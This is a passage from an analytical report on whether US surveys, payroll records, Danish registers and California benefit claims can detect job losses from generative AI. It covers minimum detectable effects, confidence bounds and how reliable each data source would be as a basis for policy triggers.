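If sampling error were the only source of noise, surveys should be able to detect effects much smaller than 1 point. If each group's unemployment rate has a standard error of 0.20 points in a single month, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of 0.28 points. Monthly samples overlap, so suppose that several years of them provide only 12 independent readings before ChatGPT's release and 12 after. The standard error of the change in the difference is then 0.28 × √(1/12 + 1/12), or 0.12 points, which gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.3 points.

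This calculation treats respondents as if their luck were unrelated, but workers in one occupation often lose their jobs for the same reason. When interest rates rise and fewer people buy homes, for instance, mortgage officers across the country may be laid off together. Interviewing twice as many of them would measure the fall more precisely, but would not help separate it from an effect of AI. For that, researchers need more occupations, ideally ones that respond differently to interest rates. If a group contains G equally large occupations, the error in its average is roughly

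standard error² = sampling error² + (typical occupation-wide shock)²/G

Suppose the exposed and unexposed groups each have 25 such occupations, and each occupation's unemployment rate typically moves by 1 point between the two periods for reasons unrelated to AI. The average of each group then moves by 1/√25, or 0.2 points, and the difference between the groups by 0.28. Adding the sampling error brings this to 0.31, so the minimum detectable effect is 0.86 points instead of 0.3. Quadrupling the size of the CPS would reduce it only to 0.81.

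Researchers allow for these shocks by clustering errors by occupation. They base the standard error on how much whole occupations differ from the model's predictions, without assuming that people in the same occupation are independent. In this example, an analyst who skipped that step would report a standard error of 0.12. If AI had no effect, the analyst would still find a "significant" one about 46 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent, and could set off a policy trigger by mistake. Even clustered standard errors may be too small, because a single shock can affect several occupations. The pandemic, for example, raised unemployment much more among workers with little exposure to AI, who more often had to work in person.

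Shared shocks could explain why Massenkoff and McCrory put their limit at 1 point, but they do not say in their main paper how they grouped errors. The limit is also a rough figure, so it may simply be cautious.

### People whom unemployment misses

Massenkoff and McCrory chose unemployment because it measures people who want work and cannot find it, whereas a fall in job advertisements for one role might be offset by openings in another. But a graduate who never gets a first job has no previous occupation, so if she keeps looking, the CPS counts her as unemployed but cannot place her in the exposed or unexposed group. If she stops looking or returns to university, she is not counted as unemployed.

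The national count of first-time jobseekers is also too noisy to show a modest increase. It was 778,000 in October 2026, and a change of 154,000 over six months would have been significant at the 90 percent level, according to BLS. At the stricter standard used here, the minimum detectable change is about 260,000, a third of the total. Unemployment figures also exclude exposed workers who keep a job but lose hours or pay.

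To check directly whether hiring had fallen, Massenkoff and McCrory followed 22- to 25-year-olds from one monthly interview to the next and counted how many started a new job. Each month about 2 percent started one in an unexposed occupation, and this rate stayed stable. The rate for highly exposed occupations fell, averaging 14 percent less since ChatGPT's release than in 2022. Workers over 25 showed no such fall. The unemployment rate of young workers in exposed occupations stayed flat, so if the decline in hiring is real, a trigger based on their unemployment would have missed it.

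The 14 percent estimate is barely significant, and it rests on few people. If there are about 17 million Americans aged 22 to 25, the CPS interviews roughly 5,000 of them a month and can follow at most three quarters of them into the next month. A job-starting rate of 2 percent a month then means about 70 new jobs, a number that would typically vary by about 12 percent by chance. Averaging over several years reduces this noise, but a barely significant estimate is only about two standard errors from zero, so the standard error must still be about 7 percent. That makes the minimum detectable fall about 20 percent. If hiring really fell by 10 percent, this design would usually miss it, and any fall it did find significant would be overstated.

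The authors also tested several outcomes and groups. With five independent tests at the 5 percent level and no real effect, the chance that at least one would be significant is 23 percent. They add that surveys measure job changes less reliably, and that these young people may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to school. The main reason to take the result seriously is that payroll records from the company ADP show a similar fall in employment among young workers in exposed occupations.

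### What better surveys would add

In the 2026 federal budget, Congress told BLS to track AI's effects on jobs, and nine senators led by Mark Warner and Josh Hawley followed up with a letter asking for better data. In response, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) proposes adding three questions to the monthly CPS. The questions would cover whether a person used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether their employer provided it. A longer annual supplement would ask how much time AI saves and whether it has changed the size of the respondent's immediate team.

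These questions could make each response more informative by reducing the share of jobs placed in the wrong exposure group. Cutting that share from a fifth to a tenth would raise the measured difference between two equal groups from 60 to 80 percent of the true difference. Relative to sampling error, this would help as much as making the survey 78 percent larger.

However, the questions are better suited to studying adoption than job loss. A bookkeeper whose employer replaced her with AI may never have used it herself, and once unemployed she would have no work to use it for. Researchers could compare workers' answers with what happened to them in later interviews, but the workers who use AI may also be the ones it helps most. The supplement's question about team size comes closer to measuring displacement because it could reveal departed colleagues whom an employer never replaced, but respondents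 would still have to know whether AI was the reason. The foundation warns that the CPS would remain too small to analyse many individual occupations, and that its questions would not establish cause.

BLS has proposed running a second survey of 45,000 households alongside the CPS while it tests an online questionnaire. The whole plan would cost about $60 million a year. In the plan's third year, BLS would add the extra households to the official sample. If the official sample grew from 60,000 eligible households to 100,000, standard errors would fall by about 22 percent, and the minimum detectable change for the exposed quarter would drop from 0.79 to 0.61 points.

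The online questionnaire could disturb a trigger by moving the unemployment rate without any change in the labour market, because people may answer questions about looking for work differently on a screen than when speaking to an interviewer. BLS says that with two months of data, the parallel survey could detect a difference of 0.25 points between the two methods. That is as large as the national effect of a 1-point rise in the exposed quarter, so a smaller shift could go undetected and be mistaken for an effect of AI, or conceal one. BLS and the Census Bureau plan to introduce online responses in 2027, but GAO reports that funding constraints may delay full implementation.

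Adding occupations to the wage records that employers already send to the states every quarter would increase sample size the most. These records cover almost all wage and salary workers, so estimates for small occupations would no longer depend on a handful of respondents. The Foundation for American Innovation prefers this to adding occupations to JOLTS, which only about 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete each month. The federal government has limited direct authority over what states collect, though it could fund the change or legislate for it. Employers would also have to match their job titles to standard occupation codes. The records would arrive later than the CPS and would not show whether someone without a job was looking for one. Shocks that affect a whole occupation would still add noise to the estimates. In the example with 25 occupations in each group, eliminating sampling error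 would lower the minimum detectable effect only from 0.86 to 0.79 points.

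## What findings of no effect on jobs rule out

Once a study has a result, its confidence interval is a more direct guide than a minimum detectable effect to how large a job loss the data still allow. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses the intervals from several studies to work out how much job loss could have gone undetected.

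### Similar results from one survey

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, runs a tracker of AI's effect on US jobs. Its researchers first found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, they wrote in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. They said their method could miss a small effect but would detect a large one. The tracker's update of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

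The tracker now uses synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the comparison occupations so that their weighted average follows the same pre-ChatGPT path as the exposed occupations. This weighting can change the estimate a great deal. In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) first made an ordinary comparison, which suggested that AI had raised unemployment in exposed occupations by 1.2 percentage points. But the two groups had already been moving differently before ChatGPT, and when the researchers used the synthetic method, they found almost no change.

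Bharat Chandar, a Stanford economist who also tracks jobs exposed to AI, concludes in *AI and Labor Markets* (2025) that AI's overall effect on employment is probably small, but considers the CPS evidence on young workers weak. In *AI and Jobs* (2025), the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, repeated its analysis with five measures of exposure and got similar results each time.

All of these studies use the CPS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among studies with independent samples. If the survey happened to interview too many employed clerks, every study would share the error. Repeating the analysis with other exposure measures protects against a badly chosen measure, but does not narrow the interval much.

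### What Danish records exclude

Denmark has data that US researchers lack. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to monthly government records of pay and hours up to December 2024. This let them compare chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, instead of relying on a score for the whole occupation.

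The estimated effects on users' earnings and hours are close to zero, and the confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), ruled out effects larger than 1 percent. The intervals for single occupations are wider.

Whether 2 percent is precise enough depends on how large an effect AI could have had. Danish users reported saving about 3 percent of their work time, so the data rule out a fall in users' hours as large as the time they saved. However, the researchers drew their sample in June 2024 from people then working in the 11 occupations, so they missed anyone who had already lost such a job to AI and not found another.

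Comparing workplaces avoids this problem because the records also include people who have left. Humlum and Vestergaard find that total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use changed by no more than 2 percent relative to other workplaces. But many people use chatbots without encouragement. Meng and Chen assume that use is 35 percentage points higher where employers encourage it. If that is right and each user saves 3 percent of their time, turning all the extra saved time into job cuts would reduce hours by only about 1 percent, which is too small a drop for the workplace comparison to rule out.

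Humlum and Vestergaard's study can rule out more for young workers. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, the early-career share of employment changed by no more than a third of a percentage point relative to other workplaces. Meng and Chen calculate that if only young workers lost jobs, at most about 36 percent of the extra time saved could have become job losses. Humlum and Vestergaard report that the early-career share fell by about 0.6 percentage points nationally, and that even the largest decline within their confidence interval would account for only 0.14 points of that fall.

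These comparisons would still miss a hiring freeze that affected firms with and without chatbots alike, for example because all of them expected AI to replace staff. Humlum and Vestergaard call this the "missing intercept" and think it is small, partly because the 11 occupations' share of all hours worked in Denmark held steady at 20 percent.

### A benchmark based on saved time

Meng and Chen compare US employment data with an extreme case they call full conversion, in which every hour that AI saves becomes an hour of lost employment. They take the time saved from a quarterly online survey of working-age adults. According to Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the survey asks people who used generative AI for their job in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed without it. The answers range from less than one hour to more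 than four, and non-users count as saving nothing.

Between late 2024 and mid-2026, the share of work hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent, and the share of hours saved rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* warns that these figures are approximate because people estimate their own savings. The questionnaire can also affect them. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) reports that the researchers revised their 2024 results after changing the order of the questions.

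Dividing hours saved by hours of use shows that workers save about 22 minutes for each hour they work with AI. If employers converted a 2.2 percent time saving entirely into lower employment, there would be roughly 3.5 million fewer jobs, from a base of about 164 million people employed.

In Denmark, 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, so full conversion of saved time into job cuts is not a forecast. Job losses could also be higher than full conversion implies. If a company's chatbot answers customers with no employee involved, no employee reports using AI or saving time, so the survey misses any jobs the chatbot replaces.

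### From an employment gap to a bound

To work out how large a response the employment data allow, Meng and Chen first re-estimate the Budget Lab's comparison from the CPS. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment in the more exposed group grew by 1.3 percent relative to the less exposed group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −5.0 to +7.6 percent. The largest relative loss the data allow at that confidence level is therefore 5.0 percent.

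Meng and Chen next estimate how much more the exposed group uses AI. They take each occupation's observed exposure from Massenkoff and McCrory and assume that AI hours are proportional to it. In early 2026, people spent about 6 percent of their work hours with AI, and average exposure was about 13 percent, so each point of exposure corresponds to about 0.46 points of work time. Computer programmers, with an exposure of 75 percent, would spend about a third of their hours with AI. The two groups differ by about 28 points of exposure, or about 13 points of work time.

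Dividing the worst-case loss by this difference gives the upper bound on the response:

upper bound = 0.050 / (0.46 × 0.28) ≈ 0.39

The data are therefore consistent with a loss of up to 0.39 hours of employment for each hour of work with AI. If every hour AI saved became an hour of lost employment, the loss would be 0.36 hours, so the data do not rule this out. (The full method uses logarithms and adds up the occupations one by one, but the result is nearly the same.) Chandar's comparison covers a shorter period and is between the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI and the least exposed quarter. Its upper bound is 0.45 hours, and the loss if every saved hour became lost employment would be 0.35, so it does not rule this out either.

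The table shows both comparisons alongside placebo tests, which apply the same method to years before ChatGPT.

| Comparison | Period | Relative change in exposed employment | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab | Early 2022 to early 2026 | +1.3% | −5.0% to +7.6% |
| Budget Lab, placebo | Early 2015 to early 2019 | +0.8% | −5.0% to +6.1% |
| Chandar | Late 2022 to early 2025 | +0.6% | −4.9% to +6.3% |
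| Chandar, placebo | Early 2015 to mid-2017 | −3.9% | −9.2% to +0.9% |

In the last row, employment in exposed occupations fell 3.9 percent relative to the others, years before ChatGPT was released. Full conversion would produce about the same loss in this comparison. The change isn't statistically significant, but it shows that employment in the two groups can diverge this much for other reasons.

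The Budget Lab comparison also had little chance of detecting full conversion, which would have reduced exposed employment by about 4.6 percent relative to the other group. The interval implies a standard error of about 3.2 percent, so a loss of that size would have been statistically significant only about 30 percent of the time. The minimum detectable effect is about 9 percent, about twice the loss from full conversion.

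Neither comparison excludes full conversion, but the best estimates don't support it either. Both are small gains for exposed occupations. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90 percent interval would have excluded full conversion in the Budget Lab comparison, where it lies about 1.9 standard errors from the best estimate. In Chandar's comparison, it lies about 1.6 standard errors away, so a 90 percent interval would just include it.

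### An exclusion that disappeared

In one variant of the Budget Lab comparison, Meng and Chen first subtract the trend from 2015 to 2019, in case exposed occupations were already growing at a different rate. An earlier version of this analysis ruled out full conversion, but it no longer did when they reran it on the same employment data with more simulation draws.

The draws come from a bootstrap, which estimates random error by resampling the data many times. In each draw, a computer picks occupations at random from the original list, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the employment gap. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results. With the original 499 draws, only about 12 results fell beyond each limit, so the exact limits depended on a few random draws.

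Meng and Chen increased the number of simulation draws to 1,996,000. The bound was then 0.385, compared with a benchmark of 0.359, with a simulation error of 0.0005. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so with 499 draws it would have been about 0.03, slightly more than the gap between the bound and the benchmark. With that few draws, chance partly determined whether the analysis excluded full conversion.

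A trigger that depends on an interval, such as "act unless the data exclude a loss of this size," could switch on or off because an analyst restarted the simulation. More draws fix that problem easily, but other choices in the analysis can move a close result just as far. For instance, starting the earlier trend in 2017 instead of 2015 lowers the bound to 0.370, less than half as far from the benchmark as before.

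### When the occupational wage survey could detect full conversion

Meng and Chen also use the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, which cover far more workers than the CPS. They compare employment growth from May 2022 to May 2025 with AI exposure across 686 occupations. Occupations one standard deviation more exposed grew 0.7 percent less, with a standard error of 0.76 percent. Full conversion would imply a difference of about 1.2 to 1.4 percent, well inside the confidence interval.

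If the estimate stayed the same, its standard error would have to fall by 51 to 64 percent before the end of the interval reached the full-conversion benchmark. That would normally take four to eight times as much independent data. Surveying more employers would not be enough, because it would not remove the error caused by shocks to whole occupations.

The estimate also depends on which occupations the analysis compares. The 0.7 percent figure comes from comparisons within broad occupational groups, such as one office job with another. Without that restriction, the difference grows to 2.7 percent and is clearly significant. But the unrestricted comparison already showed a difference of 1.6 percent between 2016 and 2019, so it may reflect an older trend, and a trigger based on it could easily have fired by mistake.

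Later data should be more informative, mainly because people are using AI more. Meng and Chen project how the smallest response the survey could detect with 80 percent power changes as new years of data arrive. They assume that the mix of occupations and the differences in exposure stay the same, and that AI hours are known exactly. For comparisons over the latest three years, they keep the standard error at its May 2025 value. For comparisons that always start in the same year, they estimate the standard error from three- and six-year periods. They caution that the projection does not forecast when the data will settle the question.

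A rough calculation shows that waiting makes job losses easier to detect. The May 2025 figures combine six rounds of data collection, and Meng and Chen count no AI use in the first two, so the average time saved across all six was only about 0.9 to 1.0 percent. In the May 2026 figures, which BLS should publish by about April 2027, that average will be about 1.6 percent. If all of the saved time became job losses, employment would then differ by about 2.2 percent for each standard deviation of exposure. With an unchanged standard error, the survey would detect this difference about 80 percent of the time. The real chance is probably lower, because a four-year comparison is noisier than a three-year one. If only half of the saved time became job losses, the survey would usually fail to detect the effect.

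### If AI use does not follow exposure

All of these bounds assume that AI hours are proportional to exposure, but the limited evidence suggests a weaker link. Across 22 broad occupational groups, Meng and Chen find that AI hours rise with exposure only 0.23 times as steeply as they assume, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.56. This result may not hold for individual occupations, but other evidence also suggests that AI use is spread more evenly than the assumption implies. The exposure measure puts 379 occupations at zero, yet the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI.

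If the true figure were 0.23, the two groups in the Budget Lab comparison would differ by about 3 points of AI time instead of 13. A relative loss of 5 percent would then be consistent with a response of about 1.7 hours for each hour of AI use, nearly five times full conversion. The measured gap would not include most of the jobs AI eliminated.

The calculation also assumes that an hour of AI use has the same effect in every occupation. If AI replaced many customer service workers but led companies to hire more programmers, the average effect could be close to zero, and a bound on that average would reveal little about customer service. The estimate can also exaggerate job losses, because displaced workers may move into the comparison group. If a former clerk takes a job in a restaurant, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the comparison group, which widens the gap between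 them.

Meng and Chen chose which occupations to include after seeing the relevant results, which leaves room for unconscious bias. They disclose this and report results under alternative choices. With a later cutoff for including occupations, for example, the relative gain in exposed employment falls from 1.3 percent to 0.8 or 0.9 percent. The bound would then be further from ruling out full conversion.

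### How large a loss the data exclude

The same intervals are evidence against very large job losses. If each hour of AI use removed 0.39 hours of work, and 6 percent of work hours involve AI, national employment would fall by about 2.4 percent, or 3.9 million jobs. If AI hours are proportional to exposure, the Budget Lab comparison excludes a larger loss by early 2026. Chandar's comparison excludes losses above about 2.1 percent by early 2025. With the weaker link of 0.23 between AI hours and exposure, the Budget Lab limit rises to about 10 percent of employment, or 17 million jobs.

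A loss of that size would be very hard to miss in the national figures. If 3.9 million people lost their jobs and all kept looking for work, the unemployment rate would rise by about 2.3 points, five times the change that the CPS can reliably detect between two months. The loss could stay hidden only if most of these people found other work or stopped looking, or if an unrelated boom offset it.

These limits rule out mass displacement having already happened. In May 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Even 10 percent unemployment would mean about 10 million more unemployed people than in October 2026. But his prediction runs until 2030, so the data cannot yet show whether he was wrong.

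Unemployment rates for exposed workers put a much weaker limit on possible job losses than employment does. Meng and Chen re-estimate Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison and find that unemployment among exposed workers rose by 0.21 points relative to unexposed workers, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.58. The upper end is below the original study's stated detection limit of 1 point, and at first seems to allow only a small loss of jobs.

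However, people do not stay unemployed for long. In Meng and Chen's model, 45 percent of unemployed people find work or stop looking each month, and many people who lose a job never become unemployed. If AI displaced people at a steady rate from late 2022, the number still unemployed would equal only about 3 percent of the jobs lost so far. A rise of 0.58 points would then be compatible with the loss of about a fifth of all jobs in the exposed group. That is an extreme scenario, and Meng and Chen treat it as weaker evidence than their employment results, partly because it assumes nobody who leaves unemployment returns to it. Quick re-employment would also reduce the harm, unless the new jobs paid much less. Neither the employment nor the unemployment figures would show such a pay cut.

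## Payroll records and benefit claims as faster signals

In a typical month the CPS reaches between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, too few to show whether companies have stopped hiring them. Payroll companies and state benefit offices hold records on millions of people, often with a job title, and can count those people within weeks. But they keep these records to pay wages and benefits, so the people in the records are not a random sample of workers. They can also change what they record or stop sharing it.

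### The gap among young workers in ADP's records

ADP runs payroll for US firms that together employ more than 26 million people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used a sample of its records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They kept only firms that appear in every month, because otherwise a client leaving ADP would look like a mass layoff. They ranked occupations by how many tasks a language model could speed up, divided them into fifths, and compared employment in each age group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

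Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11 percent. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10 percent. The study's headline figure combines the two:

shortfall = 1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. It fell by 11 percent, and growth in the less exposed jobs accounts for the rest of the gap. The economists caution that this comparison between two groups is not an estimate of AI's effect.

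Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 percent. Across all ages, employment grew by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample, so a trigger that pooled exposed workers of all ages would have detected very little.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers left or lost those jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs. Base pay hardly diverged, although the records exclude bonuses and shares. A trigger based on layoffs or salaries would have missed the change. The declines were largest in occupations where people mostly have Claude carry out tasks outright. Young workers' employment grew 8 to 10 percent less for each additional standard deviation of this kind of use.

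The estimate is not very precise, even with millions of records. As with the CPS, the number of occupations limits precision, and here there are about 600. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, the gap for young workers is 18 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.6. The minimum detectable effect is therefore about 10 points. A true gap of 5 points would have produced a statistically significant estimate less than a third of the time.

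The first version of the study came out in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release, but the records could have revealed the gap sooner. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results every month, shows that the decline was already statistically significant in 2024, even with the broadest set of controls for other causes. At least eight months of the delay therefore came from the time it took to analyze the records and publish the results.

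### What changed between versions

On the simpler measure the study now uses, the gap grew by 4 points, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. Successive versions of the study led with declines of 13, 16 and 19 percent, which would suggest growth of 6 points in less than a year, but the first two figures came from regressions that adjusted for shocks to individual firms and the third did not. A law that referred to "the study's headline estimate" would therefore have changed measures without anybody amending it.

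The adjusted estimates were less stable. The economists originally estimated that by August 2025, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth had fallen by 11.7 log points (roughly 11 percent) relative to the least exposed fifth within the same firms. They have since improved how they match occupations to exposure scores and handle missing job titles. With the same restrictions on which firms to include, the estimate is now 5.3 log points and no longer statistically significant, even though the data cover another year in which the simple gap widened. The estimated decline for the second most exposed fifth rose from 10.5 to 12.8 log points.

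The way economists handle missing job titles could determine whether a trigger fires. ADP has no title for about 30 percent of workers, so the economists fill in the gaps from the same person's earlier or later records where they can. With this method, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth was 12 percent below its November 2022 level in June 2026. When they exclude everyone without a title, it was 8 percent below. Both figures support the general finding, but a trigger set at a 10 percent decline would fire only with the first method.

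The dashboard's sample also changes every month, which is a further complication. It includes firms with five years of history at ADP, and the five-year window moves forward monthly. Richardson, ADP's chief economist, reported in the monthly summary *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in highly exposed occupations grew by 0.1 percent in the year to July 2026, after reporting a fall of 0.2 percent a month earlier. A trigger that switches on when exposed employment shrinks would have been on in June and off in July. A trigger based on the gap with the least exposed occupations would have come closer to switching on in July, because that gap widened from 0.8 to 1.0 points.

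### Why national surveys show a smaller gap

The sample of ADP's clients overrepresents manufacturers and wholesalers, underrepresents shops and restaurants, and includes hardly any firms with fewer than ten employees. Its total employment grew by 6.3 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while official private employment grew by 2.8 percent, perhaps because firms that survive for years tend to be growing. Letting firms enter and leave the sample does not solve this, because the sample's employment then falls by 3.7 percent even though national employment rose.

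The best check on the young workers' gap is the American Community Survey, a household survey that is much larger than the CPS but comes out only once a year. In its data, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth fell by 2.2 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −5.5 to +1.1. Over the same period, the gap in ADP's records was 13.2 points, far outside that interval.

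The two sources give similar results in professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where young workers in exposed jobs fell 7 points behind in ADP's records but moved 25 points ahead in the survey.

The Stanford lab plans to reweight its sample, but matching the national mix of industries would close little of the difference. Applying the survey's sector shares to ADP's five sector gaps narrows the overall gap by less than 2 points. Most of the difference is within sectors, which suggests that the hospitals and schools using ADP may differ from other hospitals and schools. The survey's weighting is also a problem. The Census Bureau changed its population weights for 2024, and an unweighted count of respondents gives a gap of 4.7 points instead of 2.2.

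Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a Census Bureau working paper that finds a pattern similar to ADP's by age and industry in government wage records. Those records don't include occupations, and they don't confirm the size of the gap in the ADP data. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the CPS in summer 2026, even after counting people who said they wanted a job but whom the official rate leaves out. Because the CPS sample is small, this is only weak evidence against a moderate rise.

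The direction of the ADP finding seems fairly secure, at least for white-collar industries, but 19 percent is not a national figure. It is also unclear whether AI caused the gap. Adding a control for education halves the estimate, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT.

### Benefit claims in California

Unemployment insurance claims come from a public agency and cover everyone who applies, so they avoid some of these problems. California's claims are also the first that researchers have regularly sorted by AI exposure. Applicants choose their last occupation from a drop-down list, and Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) score that occupation's AI exposure in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*. One version of the score uses the ADP study's rating, and the other reflects how often people use Claude for the occupation's tasks.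 Claims from occupations in the top quarter of scores, such as software developers and customer service representatives, count as highly exposed. Nobody verifies the applicant's choice of occupation, according to the California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market*.

On the first measure, highly exposed occupations accounted for 27.8 percent of claims in 2017 to 2019 and 30.3 percent in 2023 to 2025. At recent claim levels, the difference is about 4,000 claims a month. Hyman and colleagues do not consider the increase statistically significant. Even in a complete count, the share would rise if exposed occupations made up more of California's workforce than before. The number of claims from exposed workers has not surged statewide either.

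Claims did rise in some groups. Monthly claims from people with a bachelor's degree and a highly exposed job rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed workers rose by more than half and also stayed high. However, the average exposure of Bay Area claims began rising several months before ChatGPT's release, when technology companies were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. A trigger set at a 50 percent increase in these graduates' claims would have fired by July 2023, quite possibly because of such layoffs rather than AI.

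To check that the tracker can detect layoffs linked to AI, the researchers chose six large employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs to AI. They took the planned dates from legally required layoff notices and counted claims by those employers' workers in the surrounding weeks. Claims were about 100 a week before jumping in the week of the layoffs, and most of the increase came from highly exposed workers. About 58 percent of those laid off filed within ten weeks. This is good evidence that claims respond quickly to layoffs, but weaker evidence that exposure scores can identify the cause, because a software company that cut the same staff after losing customers would produce much the same spike.

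The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) published October's figures on 12 November. The three-month average of highly exposed claims fell by about 700, to 49,800, which the lab described as within the range of recent fluctuations. Changes of roughly that size can therefore go unnoticed in the statewide total. If 58 percent of laid-off workers file, all in the same month, a layoff would have to include about 3,600 exposed workers to move the average by 700, so several companies could each replace hundreds of people without a visible effect.

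Seasonal adjustment can also reverse the direction of a change. In September, claims from highly exposed workers rose slightly after adjustment, while the unadjusted three-month average fell by 2,300. The lab began publishing adjusted averages the following month. It also revises earlier months as late claims arrive.

Many people who lose work never file a claim. Some find another job quickly, leave the labour force or do not know that they could apply. Self-employed people, including gig workers, are not eligible, and neither are some immigrants. California caps benefits at $450 a week, so a well-paid engineer who expects a new job soon may not bother to apply. However, the large share of exposed claimants suggests that many such workers do.

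The most serious omission is young people. They often have not worked long enough to qualify, and graduates who have not found a first job cannot file. The tracker also leaves workers aged 16 to 25 off its charts because their numbers are too small and noisy. Flat claims are therefore compatible with the gap in ADP's records, and California's tracker would be a poor way to look for it.

### Layoff notices and online profiles

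Since March 2025, New York has asked employers directly, through a checkbox on its mass-layoff notice form, whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. National Law Review reports that after a little more than a year, over 160 companies had filed notices and none had cited AI or automation.

If those companies were a random sample, we could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 2 percent of employers filing notices would tick the box. This limit applies only to how often employers declare AI as a cause, and AI may contribute to job cuts much more often. A company may not know how to answer if it cut jobs partly to pay for AI and partly because sales were weak. Ticking the box could also bring bad publicity, and a tax on companies that tick it would give them another reason to leave it blank.

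Workforce-data firms such as Revelio Labs collect online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of getting data from employers. This gives them wide coverage, including outside the US, but people choose whether to have a profile and when to update it. The firms' estimates can differ considerably from official ones. Revelio estimated that US employment grew by 75,000 a month in the three months to January 2025, compared with 232,000 in the official figures, according to the Economic Policy Institute (2026), a think tank. The benchmark revision for March 2025 later lowered the official figures by the equivalent of about 72,000 jobs a month, nearly half the difference.

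Two private sources can also support opposite conclusions. In a study based on Revelio's data, the link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with ADP's records, the link with AI exposure became stronger and the link with remote work weakened. The results may differ partly because the first study inferred seniority from job roles and the second used age.

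Call centre employment shows how long it can take to recognise a turning point, even with frequent data. In October 2026, Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment was 5.3 percent below its peak in December 2023, almost three years earlier. As late as May 2026, the headline of Rogelberg's Fortune article *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* described overseas call centre employment as "still skyrocketing". Both could be partly right, because Revelio found that the decline began in rich countries.

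A peak is hard to spot at the time because the first fall looks like any other bad month. If call centre employment declined steadily, it lost only about 0.16 percent a month. At that rate, a rule triggered by a 2 percent fall from the peak would have fired after about a year, around the start of 2025. A 5 percent rule would not have fired until the middle of 2026. The 2 percent rule would have given a warning a year and a half earlier, but it would also fire more often during temporary dips.

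### What each source could support in law

ADP has already withdrawn data that a public body relied on. Since at least 2018, it had given the Federal Reserve weekly figures covering about a fifth of private-sector workers, with only a one-week lag, according to a letter to the company from the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (Warren, 2025). ADP stopped sharing the data after a Federal Reserve governor cited it in a speech in August 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Fed's Loss of ADP Labor Statistics Adds to Data Vacuum* (2025). The loss became public during the government shutdown, when the official jobs figures were also unavailable.

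CPA Practice Advisor's *ADP Rolls Out Weekly U.S. Payrolls After Halting Data to Fed* reported that ADP soon began publishing its own weekly estimate, but that its chief economist declined to explain why the company had stopped giving data to the Federal Reserve. The estimate is a four-week average of the change in total private employment, so it would not replace detailed records for studying young workers in jobs exposed to AI.

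The Stanford study also depends on ADP, which provides the records under an agreement that prevents the economists from releasing them. ADP may review the paper to protect confidential information. Outsiders can download occupation-level results and ask for the code, but they cannot rerun the analysis on the original records. This arrangement is normal for research, but it would be a weak basis for a tax or a restriction, because a company subject to either could reasonably ask to check the figure that triggered it.

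| Source | Who could change or end it | What it could reasonably start |
|---|---|---|
| ADP payroll sample | ADP, or the researchers who choose the method | An official review, or a larger public survey |
| California benefit claims | The state agency and legislature | Retraining or extra help for people who file |
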